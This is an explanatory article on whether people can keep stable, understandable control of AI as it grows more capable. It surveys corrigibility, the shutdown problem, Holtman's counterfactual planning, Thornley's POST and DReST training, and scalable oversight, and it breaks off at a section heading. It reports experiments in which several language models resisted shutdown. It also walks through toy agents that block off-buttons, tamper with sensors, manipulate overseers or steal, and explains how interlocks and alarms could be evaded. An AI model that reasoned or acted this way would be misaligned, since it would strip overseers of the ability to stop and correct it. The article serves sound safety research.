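# Whether control of advanced AI can stay stable and understandable as capability grows

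## What it means for control to stay stable and understandable

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. One of its longest-running disputes is whether people can keep control of a system, meaning the ability to stop, correct and redirect it, once it has become far more capable than they are. Capability means how well a system achieves whatever goal it has. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) introduced much of the dispute's present vocabulary in *Corrigibility*. They noted that programmers who found a bug could, at the time, halt the system and rewrite it, but that a system at or above human level might be able to interfere with such attempts.

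Control of an AI system is stable if it keeps working, and understandable if people can follow how it works well enough to know how far to trust it and when it has begun to fail. Most of the disagreement is over whether any design can be both once the system is much more capable than its operators.

### Control and oversight

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control from oversight, which writers on AI often treat as one thing, by when a measure acts and at what level. Control acts before or during a system's operation, through engineering or day-to-day management, to prevent failures. Oversight is either part of governance or happens after the event, and it finds failures, repairs them, or gives managers a reason to avoid the next one. A fuel-injection pump runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers control it by fixing its limits in advance.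 A bank that spots a fraudulent payment and reverses it is doing oversight. Attacking a system before release to find its faults (red-teaming) is also oversight, because finding a fault prevents nothing until somebody adds a control that deals with it.

In work on advanced AI, the boundary between control and oversight is slightly different because much of the checking happens while the system runs. A control mechanism is anything built into or around an AI system that lets people stop, correct or redirect it. Oversight is when people, or tools they trust, check and judge what the system does. For example, an off-switch is a control mechanism, and an engineer who reads the logs and decides whether to press it is doing oversight.

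*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control much more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any machine gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts a food supply they depend on. The dispute over off-switches concerns only control over the AI system itself, but the paper's observations that control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular still apply. For example, a developer may be able to switch off a system that its users cannot stop.

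### Stability

A control mechanism is stable if it keeps working when the system it controls becomes more competent, learns or changes itself. Engineers are familiar with a milder version of the problem, in which the system stays the same but its surroundings change. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes that someone on board can take over driving when rain stops the sensors from working. If the only passengers are children, the plan fails even though the car hasn't changed.

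With AI, the change that destabilizes control can come from the system being controlled. Soares and colleagues observed that it is easy to program a simple agent to shut down at the press of a button. This becomes harder when the agent is capable enough to consider disabling the shutdown code, physically blocking the button, talking its programmers out of pressing it, or building a second agent without a button. A weak system has none of these options, so a successful shutdown test on one is poor evidence about a strong system. Manheim and Homewood describe a similar problem for overseers, a "treadmill effect" in which methods for diagnosing models fall behind as the models improve.

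Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it meets at least four conditions. It tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports the breakage. The fourth condition requires stability: the agent must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any successors it builds must also be corrigible. They also insisted that the agent should have no incentive to resist correction. If an agent has that incentive and is held back only by penalties or barriers, it will keep searching for a gap in them, and a smarter-than-human agent may find one that its designers missed.

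Much of the later literature addresses a narrower question, the shutdown problem, which is how to design an agent that shuts down when asked, does not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The last condition matters because an agent that does nothing would satisfy the other two.

### Legibility, and what a chess engine teaches about it

Legible means understandable by the people responsible. They may understand the control mechanism, meaning what the button does and why the agent leaves it alone. Or they may understand the system's reasoning and behaviour, for instance by reading its chain of thought, the text in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They can understand one without understanding the other.

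Manheim and Homewood argue that meaningful oversight generally requires the overseer to understand the system's inputs and outputs, its design and parts, how the parts interact, and how the whole responds to different kinds of change, because all oversight depends on detecting failures. A second reviewer may catch a mistake that the first missed through tiredness, but adding reviewers does not help if none of them know enough to recognise that kind of mistake. Their example is language models that edit complex software. Tests can check the edits, but watching them in real time achieves little, since even the developers often do not know what a change will do.

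Legibility seems to require people to foresee what the system will do, and with a more capable system they cannot. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when he tried to write about a human with amplified intelligence. In a rejection letter quoted in *Vingean uncertainty*, his editor wrote, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The same page applies the point to Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in a 1997 match (*Chess and Informatics*). Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers could not play at that level, so they must have given up the ability to foresee its moves.

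Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* generalizes this, stating that less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones when perfect play is out of reach. A commenter there objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's program line by line with pencil and paper. That is correct, but the calculation would take too long to be practical.

The programmers still had knowledge of the outcome, because they knew that Deep Blue would steer towards winning positions. *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary player, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random using the probabilities an onlooker assigns to Deep Blue's possible next moves. The onlooker would make the same forecast of the next move for both players but a very different forecast of the result. A strange move is probably a mistake if RandomBlue makes it, but probably a good move if Deep Blue does.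 Time's *Kasparov* describes such a moment, when Deep Blue, in great danger, spent two moves capturing a single pawn. This would have looked reckless in a human player, but the machine had calculated that it could get back in time.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* gives a more everyday example. A visitor whose friend is driving them to the airport can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any single turn. To do so, the visitor needs to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough, and knows the city.

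Deep Blue's designers wrote its goal themselves, but developers today largely instil goals through training, so chess is not a good guide to present AI in this respect. Conitzer (2026) warns in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that training may produce a system that seems to pursue the right objective but does so only in the range of situations its evaluators examined. If people are wrong about the goal, greater competence makes some outcome more certain, but they don't know which one. This also affects stability. Arbital points out that whoever approves the design of a more capable successor must do so without knowing exactly what it will observe or do. The approval therefore has to rest on an understanding of the design.

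### Why an ordinary planner resists shutdown

The simplest model of a goal-directed agent has few parts. At each time step the agent takes an action, the world changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is just a number. It chooses the course of action with the highest expected total. Two settings fix how much the future counts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward according to its distance in time, and the planning horizon N is the number of steps the agent counts at all:

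V = r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ²·r(3) + … + γᴺ⁻¹·r(N)

When the discount factor γ is 1, every step within the horizon counts equally. An agent with a short horizon is myopic, and in the extreme case it optimizes only for the current step or episode. An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up a system's reward.

Now suppose a machine makes 10 paperclips per step and receives one point for each. It plans over 10 steps with γ = 1. After the first step, there is a 50% chance that its operators will switch it off for good. It can instead use the first step to block the off button, making no paperclips during that step but running undisturbed for the other nine.

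| First step | Paperclips in step 1 | Expected paperclips in steps 2–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 10 | 0.5 × 90 = 45 | 55 |
| Block the button | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The machine blocks the button because shutdown would reduce the number of paperclips it makes. Its reward doesn't include survival, and it bears its operators no ill will. It would block the button whenever the chance of shutdown was above one in nine. A more competent machine would gain more by blocking. If it made 20 paperclips a step, the totals would be 110 without blocking and 180 with it, so the advantage would double from 35 to 70. Competence also determines whether the machine can block the button at all. A machine with exactly the same goal but too weak to reach the button would comply and look perfectly obedient.

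The same argument applies to goals other than making paperclips. Stuart Russell's version, which Conitzer quotes, is that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The general claim, called instrumental convergence, is that a few intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, keeping one's present goals and gathering resources, would help an agent achieve a very wide range of final goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, states the version that worries people most, which is that suitably intelligent and strategic planners have, by default, instrumental incentives to gain and keep power. If this is right, people can expect a capable agent to have an incentive to seek power even when they do not know its goal. There are exceptions, such as an AI whose primary goal is to be shut down, which Conitzer proposes.

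Researchers disagree about how much the instrumental convergence claim predicts. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals need not sacrifice the rest to one of them. It can also seek some power without seeking enough to disempower humanity.

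*The Veto Variable* (2026) defends a weaker claim that doesn't depend on which goals are common. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some period, shutdown before that period ends lowers the agent's success. The paper concedes that this gives the agent an incentive to avoid shutdown but doesn't predict that it will, because the claim doesn't establish how strong the incentive is. At a 5% chance of shutdown, for example, complying is worth 95.5 paperclips to the paperclip machine and blocking is worth 90. The risk of shutdown lowers the machine's expected output, but blocking would lower it more, so the machine complies.

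Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, also finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts how much it predicts, because it is not always possible to tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. The dispute over control is largely about such agents, so this exception makes the argument harder to dismiss.

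### What the toy model leaves out

The paperclip machine has one goal and treats the button purely as an obstacle. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that urgent requests to stop also give an agent evidence that continuing may have terrible results, so an agent that cares at all about human preferences may serve its own goals better by complying. This argument depends on the agent caring about those preferences, which designers find hard to guarantee, but it shows that resistance follows from particular assumptions about the agent and not from planning alone.

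Trained language models need not be planners of this sort. As Conitzer notes, a goal in a prompt is only one influence on what a model writes, alongside its training and any higher-level instructions. The shutdown experiments that Thorstad reviews are fairly consistent with this view. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown cut that to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over all others. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request the next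 task, and the models stopped resisting.

Clearer wording would not change the paperclip machine's calculations. On one low-stakes task, the behaviour of the 2025 models looks more like confusion over which instruction takes priority than like planning for survival. More capable models could behave differently.

### Two kinds of horizon

The planning horizon N differs from the widely quoted 50% task-completion time horizon used by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, though the two are easy to confuse. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's measure, which is the time humans typically take over tasks that a model completes with 50% success. METR (2026) has since stressed that this is not the length of time an AI can work independently, since models that solve a task are usually much faster than people. A system could finish a job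 that takes a person a full day while counting consequences only to the end of a one-hour episode, and an agent that plans years ahead could fail at ten-minute tasks.

### Four positions

Some researchers want to design agents that see no reason to resist control. Soares and colleagues set this aim in 2015, and Nayebi (2026) restates their criteria. Koen Holtman's counterfactual planning pursues the same aim by having the agent plan in a model of the world that its designers deliberately make different from the real one. Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others put their hopes in scalable oversight, in which weaker overseers judge the work of stronger systems with help from AI, for example by listening to two systems debate. Evan Hubinger and a Google DeepMind team led by Sebastian Farquhar have explored myopia, in which an agent gives little or no weight to the future and so has less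 reason to block a shutdown button. Roman Yampolskiy holds that no control system will last. Manheim and Homewood think it is far from clear that anyone can ever control frontier AI robustly, and they cite Yampolskiy's 2023 paper with Mario Brcic for the view that doing so is fundamentally impossible.

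## The case for building control into the agent

Guards and penalties might keep the paperclip machine away from its shutdown button for a while, but their success depends on how competent its operators are compared with the machine. The case for building control into the agent is that control would no longer depend on people outmatching it. If the machine ranks being shut down as no worse than continuing to run, it has no reason to block the button, and becoming more competent does not give it one.

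### Utility indifference and its faults

Soares and colleagues had such an agent in mind when they set out their four criteria for corrigibility. They examined utility indifference, a method from their co-author Stuart Armstrong that adds a correcting term to the agent's utility function, the rule that gives each outcome a number. If the agent is shut down, the term gives it exactly the utility it would have expected from continuing to run.

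Shutting down the paperclip machine after the first step loses 90 paperclips, so the correcting term adds 90 points. Complying is then worth 10 + 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 90 = 100 points, while blocking the button is still worth 90. For a machine twice as productive, the values would be 200 and 180. However productive the machine becomes, blocking the button loses it one step's output with no gain.

The machine's calculation no longer includes the probability of shutdown. Complying is worth 100 points whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so the machine behaves as though nobody could ever switch it off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) points out that this leaves the machine with no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely. If the wire to the button frays, the machine won't mend it, because the repair would take time away from making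 paperclips and earn no points. It has no reason to put a button on a successor either. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) adds that such an agent will make long-term investments even when its operators will almost certainly switch it off before those investments produce a return.

Soares and colleagues also described an incentive to "manage the news" by arranging in advance for shutdown to follow bad news and resistance to follow good news. Utility indifference therefore produces an agent that tolerates its shutdown button, which is only the first of the four criteria.

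### Planning in a world where the button does nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, also aims for indifference but achieves it by changing the world in which the agent plans. His design separates this planning world from the learning world, where the agent acts. For a deployed system, the learning world is the real world. The agent records the state of that world, its action and what happened next, and a machine learning system turns this record into a prediction function, L. Given a state and an action, L gives the probability of each possible next state. Holtman writes S for the true probabilities, so learning has gone well when L is close to S.

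The planning world is a model inside the agent's computer. It starts from the present state and uses L to project what would follow from each course of action. The agent finds the course that earns the most reward in the planning world, takes the first action of that course in the real world, and builds a new planning world for the next step. An ordinary agent makes its planning world as accurate as it can, but the designers of a counterfactual planner make its planning world inaccurate on purpose. For instance, they can end the planning world after a few steps, which gives the agent a short horizon.

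Holtman's main example is an agent with three safety interlocks, which are mechanisms that stop a machine under set conditions. The real agent has an operating mode, either "go" or "stop", and it switches permanently to "stop" if any of these things happens:

- Someone presses the stop button.
- The agent has run for more than a fixed number of time steps. This covers the case where the overseers can no longer act.
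- The total reward the agent expects in its planning world rises above a fixed cap. This guards against an agent that gains power faster than people can reach the button.

Once stopped, the agent does nothing at every later step, though Holtman notes that a more advanced version could run a prepared shutdown routine.

The planning world contains none of these interlocks. If a person in the planning world presses the stop button, the agent there keeps working. Guarding the button there would use resources and achieve nothing, so the best plan leaves it alone. The real agent follows that plan, so it leaves the real button alone too.

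Holtman argues that the objection that a clever enough agent would remove its interlocks to get more reward confuses two agents. Only the agent in the planning world has the reward function. The real agent carries out whatever the planning world recommends, and it has no reward of its own that the interlocks could reduce. He adds that anyone who insists on describing the real agent as a reward maximizer can award it one point each time it takes the recommended action, and by that measure it already behaves perfectly rationally.

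### Changing the agent's goal while it runs

A stop button is a crude form of correction, and people are unlikely to write a good reward function for a capable agent on the first attempt. Holtman imagines owners who want their agent to maximize human happiness but cannot define it, so they reward the agent for the number of smiling humans. When the agent finds the first loophole, the owners want to count only people who are not on smile-inducing drugs. Holtman therefore gives the agent an input terminal through which its owners can send a new reward function.

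Without further precautions, the terminal makes the agent more dangerous because the agent could use it too. Suppose the agent's current reward function counts new paperclips. In one step, it can either make 10 paperclips or enter a new reward function that gives 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points whatever happens.

| Action | Reward in this step | Next reward, ordinary planning world | Next reward, Holtman's planning world |
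|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | At most 10 | At most 10 |
| Enter the huge reward | 0 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | At most 10 |

In the ordinary planning world, the agent gives up 10 points and gains a number of points with ten thousand zeros. The gain is so large that a 1% chance of beating the humans who guard the terminal would justify attacking them.

Holtman removes this incentive by changing the diagram that defines the planning world. Arrows in the diagram run from causes to effects. In the ordinary version, an arrow runs from the terminal's signal at each step to the reward for that step, so an action that changes the next signal also changes the next reward. Holtman reroutes these arrows so that every future reward depends on the current signal, which the agent can no longer alter. Future signals remain in the diagram but don't affect any reward. Entering the huge function would therefore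 lose the agent 10 paperclips and gain it nothing, so it makes paperclips.

The owners can still change the goal. When they enter a new function, the agent's next planning world starts from the new signal, and the agent plans by the new function from then on. Before the change, the agent has nothing to gain by hastening or preventing it.

### Why competence does not undo the design

A more competent agent learns a more accurate L and finds better plans, but neither change brings back the incentive to guard the button. S describes how the environment responds to the agent's actions and does not include the rule that stops the agent, so even a perfect L would leave the interlocks out of the planning world. A perfect planner would find the best plan for a world in which the button does nothing, and that plan would spend no effort on the button.

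This reasoning does not require the agent to be weaker than its overseers, which is the main attraction of built-in control. Unlike an agent held back by penalties or barriers, Holtman's has no direct incentive to get around its controls. He also includes a third interlock that caps the agent's power, and he thinks researchers have given too little attention to limiting power.

Holtman also argues that the design is easier to understand than its predecessors. An earlier agent with a terminal, which he built using indifference methods, behaves in exactly the same way, but its reward function had a complicated balancing term, and he needed dense mathematical proofs to establish that it was safe. With the diagram, a reader can check the same property by following arrows. Holtman defines an agent as indifferent to something if it would expect the same total reward however that thing turned out.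 If no path runs from the agent's decisions through the terminal's future signal to a reward, the agent is indifferent to the signal. He calls this "almost a tautology" for anyone who reads the diagram as the specification of a simulator.

This helps the people who have to decide whether to trust the mechanism, because a proof is of little use to someone who cannot follow it. Holtman wanted a vocabulary that people outside a handful of specialists could use in policy discussions, though he admits that his still contains too much mathematics for some of them. Even people who understand why the agent ignores its terminal may not know what it is planning, because Holtman allows for learning systems whose planning worlds are almost black boxes.

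The diagram also leaves out a lot of detail. At each step, it shows the terminal's signal separately but groups together the rest of the world, including the people, the wiring and the terminal's metal casing, even though the agent's reward depends on all of them.

### The failures that Holtman concedes

The people in the planning world are models of real people, so they expect the stop button to work. Holtman considers an agent that could make more paperclips by threatening to kill everyone who refuses to help. The agent may predict that people will give in more readily if it first blocks their access to the button. The button cannot stop the agent in the planning world, but blocking it still frightens people into helping. The agent then has an indirect incentive to block the button, and will try to do so in the real world.

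If the planning world predicts that overseers will always reach the button first, this incentive disappears. If the agent finds a plan with a good chance of winning the race, it may act on that plan. The plan's expected reward may exceed the cap, in which case the agent stops before taking the first step. Otherwise, as Holtman says, the agent has become unsafe. A more capable agent predicts people better and wins more races. The claim that control holds at any level of competence is therefore sound for the direct incentive to resist shutdown, but not for incentives that work through other people.

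The terminal has a similar weakness. An agent that is indifferent to the terminal's signal may still take the terminal apart for spare parts or melt it down for paperclips. Holtman would place the terminal far from the factory and keep a steady supply of scrap metal closer by. In his earlier simulations, people in the planning world physically attacked the agent because their terminal did not work, and this affected the agent's behavior outside the planning world in complicated ways.

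He proposes several defences against an agent that tampers with its own sensors or computer to register more paperclips than it has made. The first is to cap the reward for each step, say at 5,000 paperclips, so that tampering gains the agent at most a fixed total, B. The second is to put burglar alarms around the sensors and the computer, with a penalty of 200 × B for any breach they detect. An agent with a 99% chance of evading the alarms would still face an expected penalty of 0.01 × 200 × B = 2B for a gain of at most B, so it would have no reason to tamper.

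Raising the penalty much further can backfire, because the agent may start building defences around the alarmed zones to stop anyone else from setting off the alarms. Holtman's alternative is a honeypot, a button that gives more reward than any tampering could and sits in a zone with a smaller penalty. An agent that has found an easy way past the alarms will go to the honeypot first. Pressing the button triggers an interlock, which the agent has no motive to disable because the interlock does not exist in its planning world.

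All of these defences depend on L being roughly right. A system that had only memorized what followed each past state would match its records perfectly but be useless for predicting the effects of actions it had never tried. Random exploration helps prevent this by adding unfamiliar actions to the record, but a random action may break an interlock. Holtman says no technique can provably reduce these risks to zero. He recommends several redundant safety mechanisms and layers of oversight, and he considers it an unsolved problem to stop any further agents that the first one builds.

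### Thornley's theorems

Elliott Thornley, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asks what an agent's preferences would have to be like for it to leave its button alone. Thorstad sets out a theorem that Thornley proved in 2024. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make one more likely. Thornley makes six assumptions about the agent:

1. Its preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
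2. If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
4. It does not mind if probability moves between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
5. It plans by working backwards from what it expects to choose later.
6. It cares about the results of tampering with the button but not about the tampering itself.

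Thornley shows that such an agent will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably cause the button to be pressed.

The agent might have no preference between a short working life and a long one, but Thornley explains why this is hard to arrange. If an ordinary agent that wants paperclips values the two lives equally, adding a single paperclip to the long life makes the agent prefer it, and the agent may resist shutdown to get it. If the long life instead has one paperclip fewer, the agent may seek shutdown. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show that, under modest conditions, agents will rarely value the two exactly equally.

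Thorstad notes that some natural responses to Thornley reject the sixth assumption. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting but drops it when asked. Designers could likewise train an agent to dislike interfering with its own shutdown. Thornley supports this as one line of defence but doubts that it will be reliable, because what counts as resistance depends on what people want. An agent that manipulates its user to keep running is resisting shutdown, but one that keeps running because its user is satisfied with it is not. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from being rewarded for the right behaviour. Since developers have no good way to check which lesson it learned, Thornley would rather instil something much simpler.

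### Preferences only between lives of the same length

The knife-edge argument assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning roughly that whenever the agent has no preference between two options, slightly improving one makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. He defines a trajectory as the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown. Under his condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but never between trajectories of different lengths.

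"Preference" here refers only to behaviour. An agent prefers one option to another if it always picks that option, and lacks a preference if it picks at random. Thornley gives the example of someone who always picks mint ice cream with chocolate chips over plain mint, but picks at random between pistachio and either kind of mint. A POST agent likewise picks at random between long and short trajectories, and no improvement to either, however large, makes it prefer one.

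Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between allowing shutdown and resisting it, because outside training it never chooses between lengths that are certain. It chooses between gambles, since a competent agent knows that shutdown could come early or late whatever it does. An agent that gave any possible length a probability of exactly zero would be reasoning poorly, because no evidence could then change its mind.

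Thornley next argues that a competent agent will not give anything up to change the odds of outcomes when it has no preference between them. If an ice cream shop spins a wheel to choose your flavour and you like all the flavours equally, you will not pay a dollar to bias the wheel. A POST agent has no preference between long and short trajectories, so it will not give anything up to make a long one more likely. He calls this property Neutrality.

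His main example is an agent that cares only about paperclips. It can make 1 paperclip in the first step if it allows shutdown and none if it resists, but resisting makes a second step much more likely. If there is a second step, it makes 2 more.

| Choice | Total if shutdown comes after one step | Total if shutdown comes after two steps | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% likely) | 3 (10% likely) | 1.2 |
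| Resist | 0 (10% likely) | 2 (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent chooses the option with the highest expected total, so it resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip in both cases, so the neutral agent allows it. Thornley expects the same result in nearly every situation, because almost any act of resistance uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have spent on its goals. A neutral agent can therefore let its owners shut it down even if it has a goal they would hate.

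### From Neutrality to a useful agent

Neutrality alone leaves many choices undecided. Suppose an agent that works for its user's bank balance can earn $1 now, or nothing now and $3 in the next step. The first option is better if shutdown comes after one step and the second is better if it comes after two. To settle such cases Thornley derives a stronger property, Neutrality+. The agent chooses X over Y whenever

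Σ u(X, given length l) > Σ u(Y, given length l)

where u is expected utility and the sum runs over every possible length l. An ordinary agent would first multiply each term by the probability of that length, which depends on its choice. A neutral+ agent leaves those probabilities out. Earning $1 now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and waiting scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent makes the investment.

To derive this, Thornley first needs a common scale, so that a gain at one length can compensate for a loss at another. Designers set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular fifty-fifty gambles. Thornley then takes an option with a higher sum than its rival and makes it very slightly worse. The common scale lets him shift utility from the lengths where the option is ahead to those where it is behind, and the agent is indifferent to each shift. Eventually the option is at least as good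 as its rival at every length and better at some, so under Neutrality the agent chooses it.

A neutral+ agent behaves as though it could not change its chance of shutdown, but it need not treat that chance as zero. Designers can choose the scale so that the agent gives early shutdown as much weight as they like. This deals with Thornley's complaint that Armstrong's agents, and those in an earlier proposal of Holtman's, invest for a future they will probably never see. Thornley also claims that his agents, unlike theirs, have an incentive to remain able to respond to shutdown commands. It is hard to see how this would apply to the frayed wire. Mending the wire uses resources and only makes earlier shutdown more likely, so a neutral agent would not spend resources on mending it or on cutting it. Thornley says that he is aiming only at shutdown, not at the full list of 2015 criteria.

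Like Holtman's design, the argument sets no upper limit on the agent's competence. It also depends on that competence, since Thornley expects skill at pursuing its goals to lead an agent to avoid absolute certainties and pointless bribes.

### Where neutral agents still misbehave

A neutral agent may block shutdown by accident, for example if the best site for its paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button. Thornley proposes installing several independent ways to shut the agent down.

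An agent might also treat its own survival as evidence of its power. Suppose that resisting and surviving would convince it that it could make 10 paperclips in the second step instead of 2. Resistance now scores 0 + 10 against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown, so Neutrality+ favours resistance. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would resist only feebly. In his example, feeble resistance raises its chance of reaching the second step from 10% to 10.01%. This reply depends on guesses about what future agents will infer from their own survival.

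Neutral agents can also "manage the news", as Soares and colleagues feared. Thornley describes an agent that will see the result of a coin toss and stands to earn an extra $3 on one result if it is still running. Before the toss, it could build a robot to resist shutdown on its behalf if that result comes up. A free robot would raise the agent's score from 4.5 to about 5.3, but a $1 robot would lower it to about 3.3, so the agent wouldn't build it. The robot stops being worthwhile at about 42 cents. Thornley thinks that people can keep such arrangements expensive, and that the agent will choose the cheapest version, which is likely to be easy to spot. But a more capable agent may be able to build robots more cheaply, so growing capability threatens this safeguard more than it threatens the main argument.

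The most troubling consequence is recklessness. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2. If it is still running in the next step, it will earn a further $100. It has a 99% chance of reaching that step if it works honestly and a 1% chance if it steals. The expected total is about $100 for working and $3 for stealing, but the neutral agent steals, because stealing pays a dollar more whether or not it reaches the next step. Thornley replies that the owners can shut the agent down and retrain it to care about the law. They would need to get POST right at the first attempt, but could then correct everything else as they went. This works if they discover the theft and if they can tolerate the reckless act happening once.

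### Putting the designs into a neural network

Holtman's design fits a system in which learning and planning are separate. In model-based reinforcement learning, the system learns a model of its environment and plans with it, so designers can alter the planning world without changing the learning. In model-free reinforcement learning, the system learns directly which actions earn reward and has no separate model to alter. Holtman says that adding his three interlocks to such a system is very straightforward. For counterfactual planners in general, he says designers could in theory reward a model-free system for doing whatever the planner would have done, but training might take impractically long.

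Control is harder to build into language models because their knowledge of the world and whatever goals they have are spread through the same trained weights, with no known place where a designer could redirect a causal link. Thornley objects that Armstrong's proposals and Holtman's earlier one specify a utility function without giving any method for instilling it.

Even a sound theory can fail under the wrong training method. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong proposed a way to train agents so that interruptions never teach them to avoid being interrupted. Thornley and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Jan Leike and others based on this proposal. An agent trained with the Rainbow algorithm allowed shutdown, as the theory predicted, but one trained with the A2C algorithm learned to resist it.

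POST has the advantage that developers can train for it directly. Thornley and colleagues designed a reward scheme called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent plays many short rounds in the same setting, and each coin of value c that it collects earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here i is the number of the round, N is how many times the agent has already chosen a trajectory of this length, k is how many lengths are available, m is the most it could collect at this length, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. Repeating a length lowers the reward for choosing it. With λ at 0.9 and two possible lengths, an agent that has played two short rounds would receive 0.9 times the basic reward for a third short round and about 1.11 times for a long one. The agent cannot tell which round it is in, so it cannot alternate between lengths. Thornley and colleagues prove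 that any policy that receives the maximum expected reward over the whole series chooses the length at random and then collects as much as it can.

They tested the scheme on very simple agents in nine gridworlds, small mazes of squares containing coins. In their main example, a round lasts 4 steps, or 8 if the agent steps on a button that delays shutdown, and the most valuable coin is worth collecting only in the longer round. A perfectly neutral agent presses the button half the time. The agents learned to choose randomly between round lengths and to collect coins effectively at each length, and they needed few more rounds of training than agents trained in the ordinary way.

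Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the work to neural networks. Their trained game-playing agents scored 11% higher on usefulness than ordinary ones with one training algorithm, and 18% higher with another, in tests on new settings. They also fine-tuned two language models, which *Towards Shutdownable Agents* identifies as Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and these reached nearly the maximum scores for both usefulness and neutrality. The researchers then put the models in an unfamiliar situation where they could pay to influence when shutdown would happen. Cullen and colleagues report these results:

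| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of paying to influence shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

Thornley and colleagues score an agent's usefulness as the share of available coins it collects given the round length it has chosen, so choosing a short round with fewer coins does not lower the score. The scores therefore do not settle Thorstad's complaint that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax" on performance. Owners care about the total work they get, and a neutral agent gives some of that up whenever a longer run would have produced more.

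The shutdown results are encouraging because the training carried over to a kind of choice that the models had not practised. But they fall well short of the theory, in which a neutral agent never gives anything up to influence shutdown. A model that assigns a probability of 0.30 to making such a sacrifice would still make it fairly often if it sometimes samples answers other than its most likely one. Thornley's argument suggests that more competent agents should come closer to never making these sacrifices, since competence makes pointless ones unattractive. Two models with about eight billion parameters each are too small to test that.

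## The case for oversight that grows with the system

Thornley and colleagues could tell whether their gridworld agents had learned what was intended because anyone can count the coins an agent collects. It is much harder to tell whether a million lines of code written by an AI system are correct. If people cannot tell good work from bad, they will reward the wrong behaviour in training and won't know when to intervene. Supporters of scalable oversight hope to keep human judgement useful even after AI systems become more capable than their overseers. They rely on the claims that checking an answer is often easier than producing it and that AI can help with the checking.

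### Why checking might keep up

The overseers of an advanced AI don't have to be as capable as the system if its work is easier to check than to produce. Finding the two primes whose product is 8,633 by trying each prime in turn takes 24 divisions, but confirming the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication. This gap in effort grows with the size of the numbers, and the security of RSA encryption depends on it. Similarly, an engineer who could never have found the cause of a crash can still confirm a repair by running the program again.

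The claim about AI help is a reply to Manheim and Homewood's "treadmill effect", because an overseer whose tools are AI systems gets better tools whenever AI improves. This approach also suits language models, because it works through the rewards developers give in training and doesn't need a separate planning world for developers to alter.

However, better tools may not be enough. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2022 finding by William Saunders and colleagues that larger models become better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. Oversight can grow with the system only if models' ability to criticise improves faster than their work becomes harder to criticise.

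### Amplification

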